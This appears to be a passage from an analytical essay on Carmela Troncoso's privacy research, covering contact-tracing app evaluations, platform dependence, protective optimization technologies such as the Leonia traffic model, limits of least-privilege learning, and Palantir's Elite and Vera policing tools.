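Results were worse in Leuven, Belgium, where researchers followed a testing program for around 50,000 university students in the winter of 2021–22. *Individual level analysis of digital proximity tracing for COVID-19 in Belgium* reports that only 4.3% of exposed contacts received a warning through the app and that conventional tracing found ten times as many cases. The paper adds that GAEN's privacy protections made such evaluations harder.

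About 22% of the Swiss population used SwissCovid at its peak. Using figures from a study in Zurich, Vaudenay and Vuagnoux calculated that the app discovered 1.8% of cases there in early October 2020 and only 0.6% later that month, when infections surged and tracers most needed help. They think even these figures are too high, because some of the people counted may already have been in quarantine.

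They also challenge a claim in Troncoso's January 2021 talk that the app notified people outside the infected person's household about a day faster. The study behind it found that app users who got a warning went into *quarantine* about a day earlier, which might only mean that cautious people install apps. Of 73 contacts who received a warning within a week, nine got it before a human tracer reached them. Troncoso's slide does seem to have overstated the result.

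Reviews do not settle how well digital contact tracing worked. *The role of digital tools and emerging devices in COVID-19 contact tracing* reports large benefits, but 24 of the 37 studies it covers were modelling studies.

The British and Swiss apps both used GAEN, but Vaudenay and Vuagnoux estimate that 72% of infected users reported their result in Britain and 43% in Switzerland. The platform alone can't explain this difference. British users received their test results in the app and could report them with a tap, whereas Swiss users had to obtain and enter a 12-digit code. This supports Troncoso's view that health systems were the main weakness. It also suggests that Apple and Google's decisions, although they mattered for who was in charge, may have caused fewer deaths than slow tests and missing codes.

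### Software that no single team controls

Troncoso and Gürses had already encountered a more general version of this problem when they worked with Kostova on billing systems that depend on rented services. In the same paper, Kostova and colleagues measured how often privacy research accounts for this kind of dependence.

The researchers reviewed 118 privacy papers that appeared at three leading security conferences between 2015 and 2019. Only 23 discussed the environment in which someone might use the technology, and only 13 considered that it might change. Forty papers proposed components, which by definition must fit into a larger system, but just three considered change. They also examined 12 academic methods for building privacy into software. About two-thirds assumed that one organization controlled everything, and three-quarters assumed that developers finish the design before they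 start building. Gürses, Troncoso and Diaz's own method made both assumptions.

Industry standards mentioned rented services more often, but mostly dealt with them through contracts. Contracts can assign liability for a leak, but they do not help an engineer work out whether two privacy tools remain safe when combined.

A conference paper may leave out these details for lack of space, so the counts do not prove that the methods fail in practice. DP-3T is a better test. Apple and Google repeatedly changed the software underneath it, and each change forced the team to redo some of its privacy work. But people who never tested positive still did not have to reveal their contacts, which was the central guarantee. The methods therefore seem to be useful but take a lot of work to maintain. For a small company or a health ministry with few programmers, that may be nearly as bad as being useless.

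Gürses, Kostova and Troncoso argued that the shift to rented services in software has gone "hand in hand" with the concentration of data and computing in companies such as Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon. A company that wants to minimize data has to give up many standard tools, because they work by collecting data about users. The large companies can also gain enormous power from other people's dependence on their computers, even if they process all the data privately. The three researchers concluded that this may require political and economic intervention, which privacy engineering cannot replace.

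SwissCovid distributed infected users' keys through Amazon's network, and Troncoso listed Amazon alongside Google and Apple among the dependencies she would like to eliminate. In October 2025, the messaging app Signal went down for many users when Amazon's cloud failed. Amazon could interrupt the service even though it could not read anyone's messages. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, said that a worldwide service like hers had no realistic alternative to a handful of large cloud companies. The outage shows that Signal depends on Amazon, but because it was an accident, it is not evidence that Amazon would exploit this. AI developers depend on many of the same cloud companies.

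### Did DP-3T strengthen the platforms?

Some critics think Troncoso's team contributed to the problem she describes. Vaudenay, a cryptographer at EPFL, and Vuagnoux wrote that DP-3T "offered a boulevard for giant data collectors" to impose GAEN. An early version of SwissCovid worked on Android phones without Google's software and on Chinese phones subject to American sanctions, but the GAEN version did not.

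Swiss law required the source code of all SwissCovid's components to be public, but the government's ordinance treated GAEN as part of the phone and exempted it. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux say that Parliament "has been deceived". They infer this from the law and the ordinance being written at the same time. That is thin evidence of deception, but the exemption clearly defeated much of the requirement. It also conflicted with an April 2020 statement, written by DP-3T members and signed by more than 300 researchers, that demanded that companies open their components to public analysis.

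The philosopher Tamar Sharon made a broader criticism while the apps were still new. She argued in *Blind-sided by privacy?* (2020) that Apple and Google were using their legitimate success in technology to gain influence over health policy, where nobody had elected them. Many experts applauded because they were concentrating on privacy, which GAEN protected well. Edwards similarly complained that the debate treated privacy-preserving designs as "technological cure-alls" and neglected people without smartphones, which comes close to accusing DP-3T of techno-solutionism.

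Veale accepts much of this. He wrote that although DP-3T kept data confidential, "this does not mean it doesn't wield power". But he pointed out that governments complained about lost sovereignty before they had tried to use the law against the companies. DP-3T did not create the dependence on the companies, because a centralized app needed background Bluetooth just as much, as the British government discovered. Troncoso had also presented the app as a complement to human tracers, so the charge of techno-solutionism is only partly fair.

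The criticism is strongest on legitimacy. Apple and Google could point to respected researchers who approved of their design, and those researchers kept building apps after the companies rejected one of the researchers' conditions. Refusing to continue would have been hard to defend during a pandemic, but it was one of the few ways the researchers could have put pressure on the companies.

### The case for platform control

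A defender of Apple and Google can say that their control did what privacy advocates wanted. It stopped dozens of governments from building databases of people's contacts, and it still stops advertisers from using Bluetooth to follow people around. If any app could use Bluetooth freely in the background, most apps that did would probably have nothing to do with public health.

Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre replied to Vaudenay and Vuagnoux in *Security Issue Submission* (2020). It argued that only the manufacturers could reduce energy use at such a low level of the phone, and that storing the contact records in the system kept them away from other apps. It admitted that it had not thoroughly tested GAEN, but said that companies in control of an operating system could spy on people anyway, which is true but not reassuring. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux had acknowledged apparent security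 benefits in *Analysis of SwissCovid* (2020), alongside losses of transparency, flexibility and sovereignty.

Troncoso and colleagues concede that the companies' involvement quickly produced an international standard and brought in resources that the researchers lacked. But these benefits depended on Apple and Google wanting roughly what the DP-3T researchers wanted. Masel and colleagues argue that the companies had a strong incentive to be seen helping and to avoid a privacy scandal, but little incentive to make the apps more effective. Apple's privacy director said in 2020 that the companies could switch the system off region by region when it was no longer needed, a decision that a health ministry might reasonably want to make itself.

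Troncoso and colleagues would keep some controls because they protect users from malicious software. They want governments to develop their own infrastructure and programming skills. They also want phone makers to separate app delivery, updates and notifications from the core operating system, so that Apple and Google do not have sole control over these functions. They mention the EU's Digital Markets Act, which requires large platforms to allow other app stores.

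Neither another app store nor better programmers in the British health service would have helped much in 2020, because the iPhone's operating system restricted Bluetooth. The EU's Digital Markets Act also requires platforms to work with other companies' products, which looks more useful. In March 2025 the European Commission ordered Apple to open nine iPhone features to makers of devices such as watches and headphones, including the ability to run apps in the background. Apple challenged the order in court. The order concerns accessories, so a health ministry that wanted phones to detect each other might still need Apple's permission.

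## What does the critique say about AI systems?

SwissCovid's cryptography worked, but how much the app helped depended on doctors, test codes and two American companies. Two years before the pandemic, Troncoso and Gürses had similarly argued that a machine learning algorithm can do exactly what its designers specified while the system around it harms people.

In *POTs*, Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) criticize *algorithmic fairness*, a field in which computer scientists try to stop automated decisions from treating some groups worse than others. They credit the field with exposing discrimination but argue that it looks for harm in too few places. The paper's final version, by Bogdan Kulynych, Rebekah Overdorf, Troncoso and Gürses, appeared in 2020.

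### A fair algorithm in an unfair world

The paper borrows the software engineer Michael Jackson's distinction between a machine and the part of the world in which people use it. A *specification* describes what the machine does with its inputs, and a *requirement* describes how the world should be once the machine is running. A machine can meet its specification and still miss the requirement if its designers made a wrong assumption about the world.

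Researchers who check only a program's inputs and outputs will miss harm that happens outside it. For example, a program might divide police patrols fairly between neighborhoods, but if officers treat minorities more harshly during stops, the same number of patrols still does minorities more harm. The researchers will also miss harm to people who never use the system. A home-rental site like Airbnb could treat all its guests equally and still disrupt the neighborhoods where they stay.

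Kulynych and colleagues also object to treating bias as the only harm. A face surveillance system that was equally accurate for every skin color would still take away everyone's privacy. Removing the bias can worsen the loss of privacy, since one way to do it is to collect data from more people.

The critique's last objection is that fairness methods rely on the operator to apply them. An operator may not know whom its system hurts, may not be able to afford the remedy, or may profit from the harm. Uber could pay all its drivers by the same rules and still pay them badly.

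In a 2022 interview with EPFL, Troncoso asked about biased algorithms, "But what if they can't be fixed?" The question makes sense for face surveillance, since retraining the system won't fix it if the surveillance is the harm. But many biased algorithms can be fixed or abandoned. For example, an employer can correct a program that marks down women's résumés, or stop using it. Troncoso didn't explain how to tell in advance which flaws can't be fixed.

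### Measuring what the operator leaves out

Costs that a system imposes on users, non-users or surroundings, and that its operator does not bear, are *externalities*. Kulynych and colleagues measure them with

ΔB = B(θ*) − B(θ°)

Here θ stands for the system's settings and B for its true benefit to society. The operator cares about its own gain and about social benefit as it understands it, which may differ from B. It considers only settings where it can't do better on one goal without doing worse on the other, and from these it picks θ*, the one it thinks is best for society. θ° is the setting it would have picked in the same way if it had known B. A negative ΔB means the operator's ignorance has made society worse off.

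For example, a navigation company might count only the time its drivers save. With the settings it chooses, drivers save 100 hours a day but residents of nearby towns lose 150, so B(θ*) = −50. If it had counted the residents, it would have chosen settings with which drivers save 60 hours and residents lose 10, so B(θ°) = 50. ΔB is then −100 hours a day. Under some mathematical assumptions, the loss grows roughly with the square of the operator's error, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss.

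The equation favors operators because it assumes that they want to help. It also fails to capture the harm in the paper's own best example, face surveillance. If every possible setting of such a system is harmful, an operator with perfect knowledge would still choose a harmful one, and ΔB would be zero. Capturing that harm requires comparing the system with having no system at all. Kulynych and colleagues recognize that some harms would remain even if operators had perfect knowledge, and that no function can capture everything people need or the power that one group has over another.

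### How a town could keep out Waze

If the operator won't help, the people affected can try to change what the system senses. Kulynych and colleagues call a tool for doing this a protective optimization technology (POT). *Stirring the POTs* (Gürses, Overdorf and Balsa, 2018) describes people who had already improvised, including residents who reported false road closures to the navigation app Waze and Uber drivers who all switched off their apps at once to push up the price of a ride.

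Leonia, New Jersey, is near a bridge into New York City. When the highway was busy, Waze sent drivers through the town. Leonia closed its streets to outsiders for a while, but the closure turned out to be illegal. Kulynych and colleagues therefore looked for a way to make Waze less likely to route drivers through the town.

They modeled Leonia as 251 junctions joined by 661 road segments, each with a travel time. Waze's routing method is secret, so they assumed that it sends drivers through town whenever that is faster than the highway. A town can slow a segment with a lower speed limit, a stop sign or a speed bump. The program looks for the cheapest set of changes:

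minimize Σ c(x,y) · μ(x,y), so that t(e) ≥ t* for every route e through town

Here μ(x,y) is 1 if the town slows the segment from x to y and 0 if it doesn't, and c(x,y) is the cost of slowing it, which they set to the segment's length. t(e) is the travel time of a route, including any delays the town has added, and t* is the travel time on the highway.

Without changes, crossing Leonia takes four minutes, and Waze starts diverting drivers through the town when highway traffic slows to about 31 mph. If the town can make each road segment take up to 25% longer to cross, highway traffic can slow to 26 mph before Waze diverts drivers. With delays of up to 75%, it can slow to 19 mph.

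Residents have to use these roads too, so the researchers calculated how much longer an average trip between two points in town would take. The increase was much greater with the 75% limit than with the smaller ones, and greater in Lieusaint, a larger French town, than in Leonia.

These results are calculated, and no town has tried the tool. Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that the traffic would probably go elsewhere, which would move the harm from Leonia to its neighbors. The tool also can't help when the highway is at a standstill, because no number of speed bumps in Leonia would make the highway the faster route.

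Their other example is a bank that uses machine learning to score loan applicants and wrongly rejects some who have little money in their accounts. A group of volunteers with similar profiles could take out loans and repay them, so that the model learns from their records when the bank next retrains it. In a simulation with 1,000 German loan applications, ten such loans reduced wrongful rejections in the target group by nine, or by seven when other people's loans were also coming in. But the bank also approved more people who could not repay, which costs the bank money and could leave poor borrowers with expensive debts.

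### Are POTs just another technical fix?

In the keynote *PETs, POTs, and Pitfalls*, Troncoso (2019) argued that machine learning models may work against the people they analyze. In that case, techniques for deceiving the models, which security researchers usually treat as attacks, can protect people. POTs look like technical fixes for a problem that critics blame partly on technology, and Gürses, Overdorf and Balsa admit that if optimization is the problem, more of it might make things worse. They also consider the objections that people who use POTs are dishonest, pollute databases or take advantage of everyone else.

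Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that POTs have limits. If several groups deploy them against each other, the group with the most knowledge and money will probably win, which is the opposite of what the researchers want. A company that tracks people through many channels is also hard to fool by changing just one of them. In the loan case, they doubt that any technology can counter a lending system that charges poorer people more.

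"POTs: Protective Optimization Technologies" never says that technology alone can solve the problem, so the charge of techno-solutionism doesn't quite fit. It also presents a POT as a form of protest, because a company that blocks one shows how much it wants to keep its power, although the company might only be stopping fraud. The Leonia plan seems the most practical of the paper's examples, largely because a town government already has the right to set speed limits. The loan plan asks volunteers to go into debt to correct a bank's mistakes, when a regulator could order the bank to correct them.

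### Can a model learn only what its task requires?

Another way to protect people is to send an AI service less information. Instead of uploading a photo, a phone can process it and send only a list of numbers, called a *representation*. Some researchers hoped to achieve purpose limitation by design by training models whose representations contain only what the task needs. But other researchers had already found that the features a model uses to recognize gender can also reveal race.

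Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, which Troncoso co-wrote, prove that the hope fails under fairly broad conditions. Let Y be the answer the service needs, Z the representation, and S any other fact about the person. The service will learn whatever Y reveals about S, so the researchers count only what Z adds. They require that for every S,

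Pr[guess S correctly from Z and Y] / Pr[guess S correctly from Y] ≤ 2^γ

where a smaller γ means less leakage. They measure the usefulness of Z on the same scale, by how much it improves a guess at Y. Their theorem shows that the usefulness cannot exceed γ.

Suppose the task is to tell whether someone is smiling, and half of the people are, so a blind guess is right 50% of the time. If the representation raises this to 90%, a 1.8-fold improvement, then the service can also guess at least one other fact roughly 1.8 times as well as it could from the answer alone.

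The proof assumes that no answer is completely certain, as when people disagree about whether a face is smiling. If the answer follows exactly from the data, the limit does not apply. Troncoso's toll box can work because the charge follows exactly from the route and the tariff.

The theorem shows that a representation leaks something beyond the task but not what it leaks, which might be an odd combination of pixels that nobody would want to know. Even a phone that sent only its best guess, "smiling" or "not smiling", would leak something, because that guess can differ from the true answer and so reveals a little more about the photo. An engineer can still try to hide one particular attribute, such as race, though this usually reduces accuracy. But a company cannot guarantee that its representations reveal nothing beyond the task.

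### Privacy-preserving AI that helps surveillance

Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian (2024), in *You Still See Me*, assume that the privacy techniques work perfectly and ask what companies do with them. In 2018, Mastercard sold customer data to Google so that Google could learn how its ads affected purchases in physical shops. Two companies can use cryptography to find the people who appear in both their records, and combine what each knows about them, without showing each other the records. Google said its method kept each side from seeing the other's identifiable data.

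Yew and colleagues argue that security and commercial worries might previously have kept such records apart. If so, the cryptography made a new kind of surveillance possible rather than making existing surveillance milder.

It can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible, because data protection law mostly covers personal data and the organizations that handle it. In *federated learning*, phones train a model on their owners' data and send back only model updates. The owners might then legally count as the ones processing the data. A cloud company that computes on encrypted records might argue that it never handled personal data. Yew and colleagues present these as legal risks, and courts may disagree.

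The same techniques can serve the public. Employers in Boston used them to calculate pay gaps by race and gender without revealing their wage records to each other. The employers knew beforehand which data the researchers would use and what the researchers would calculate. Yew and colleagues would like technical limits on which calculations a system allows. Such limits would extend purpose limitation to data that the law no longer treats as personal.

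van Daalen, Jacquemin and colleagues (2025), in *A critique of current approaches to privacy in machine learning*, reach a similar conclusion from medical research. They argue that mathematical measures of privacy mostly serve the organizations that hold the data, and that researchers should look at harm instead. They are more relaxed than Troncoso's team about leaks, however, because they think attackers will rarely manage to link sensitive records to people. The patients with unusual bills in the Texas hospital data are a reason to doubt that.

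Encryption also leaves AI developers dependent on the large cloud companies. Yew and colleagues point out that private training takes more computing power, which most developers have to rent. Gürses, Overdorf and Balsa connect the cloud to the harms that POTs address. When software ran on people's own computers, its makers learned little about how people used it. A company that runs the software as a service gets constant feedback, so it can experiment on its users and keep adjusting the system for profit.

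The critique's examples include apps such as Waze and Uber. Troncoso does not appear to have taken a public position on generative AI or AI agents, and papers about traffic and face recognition are a poor basis for guessing one.

### Elite and finding people to deport

Troncoso commented on AI in policing in the Max Planck Society's 2026 interview *On Surveillance Technology in the US and Germany with Carmela Troncoso*, where she discussed two systems from the American company Palantir. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses Elite to find people to deport, and police in Bavaria use Vera to search their records. She said that she was not a lawyer, and she relied on news reports for some of her facts.

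She said that Elite "allegedly" draws on extensive public and private information to estimate how likely a person is to be a target. Police normally identify a suspect and then get a court order for more information, but she described Elite as searching everyone's data for suspects. It also gives a confidence score for a person's address, using data such as bills, family links and social media posts. Because such scores are uncertain, some innocent people will become targets. She concluded that automated targeting cannot be proportionate.

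404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, the January 2026 report that revealed the tool, confirms the address score. It says that Elite shows potential targets on a map, opens a dossier on each, and gets addresses from sources that include the US health department. It also says that ICE uses the tool to find places where many people the agency might detain could live.

Palantir (2026) denied this in a letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The company said that Elite finds likely addresses for specific people, such as those with final deportation orders or serious criminal charges, and that other departments share limited data under legal agreements. Palantir did not mention a score for how likely someone is to be a target. EFF replied that Palantir had not identified a specific legal basis for using health insurance data in this way.

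Whether Troncoso's conclusion holds depends a lot on which description is right. Suppose a program screens a million people, of whom 10,000 meet the criteria for deportation, and correctly classifies 95% of those who do and 95% of those who don't. It would flag 9,500 people correctly and 49,500 wrongly, which would be hard to call proportionate. If ICE instead looks up 1,000 people it already has orders for, and the addresses are 80% reliable, officers go to about 200 wrong homes. That is still serious, but paper files contain wrong addresses too, and officers could check before they knock. Her "cannot" seems too strong for the second case.

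Later events support her complaint about reusing data. NHPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) covers a lawsuit over data from Medicaid, the public health insurance program for low-income Americans. In December 2025 a judge allowed health officials to give ICE some details, such as addresses, about immigrants without lawful status. In January officials sent data on millions of people, including legal residents, and ICE passed it to Palantir. ICE was supposed to delete the data, but in July it found that half a dozen users still had copies. An ICE official admitted that it was technically difficult to be sure of finding every version.

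Palantir said it had purged the data. In its March letter, the company had cited a permanent log of everything that happens on its platform. But federal officials said the file had gone through a Microsoft Teams chat, which such a log presumably doesn't cover. Nothing in the report shows that ICE arrested anyone because of the extra data. People had given their addresses to get health care, though, and the court had accepted part of the reuse before anything went wrong.

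### Vera and the German police

Troncoso said that Vera is not a light version of Elite, since news reports indicated that it uses only police records. But she said it reuses data collected for other purposes, makes errors, and is biased against some groups. Her point about reuse is well founded, since the Bayerische Staatszeitung reported in November 2026 that Vera searches tens of millions of pieces of information, including data about witnesses. A civil rights group had already filed a constitutional complaint, according to heise online's *Constitutional complaint against Palantir deployment in Bavaria*.

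Her claims about errors and bias are weaker, because she gave no measurements and people disagree about whether Vera uses AI. Dirk Peglow, who leads the German detectives' union BDK, says Vera is neither AI nor predictive policing, and police use it only in selected cases. But *VeRA muss für die Kripo kommen* (2025), in the union's magazine, quotes the government of Baden-Württemberg announcing Vera as a "use of artificial intelligence". If Peglow is right, Vera may be only a fast way to search records, and the errors would come mostly from the records and the officers reading them.

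Troncoso also said that, as she understood it, the GDPR prohibits reusing records to train AI models. It is doubtful that this applies to the police, because a separate EU directive covers most of their work on crime.

Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, called Vera "absolutely sensible and necessary" in the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Herrmann* (2025) and said that only Palantir had met the tender's strict requirements. According to heise online's *Palantir*, Bavarian police used Vera almost a hundred times between September 2024 and mid-May 2025, and police also use such software for property crimes. Each search can reach people who were never suspects, even though this is not mass surveillance in the sense of constant use.

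North Rhine-Westphalia decided in 2026 to replace Palantir with Celonis, a Munich company, and its government said this would strengthen the state's digital sovereignty. Like Palantir's software, the new software will link details about a person from many databases. The state will depend less on an American supplier, but a witness whose name is in those databases may not notice any difference.
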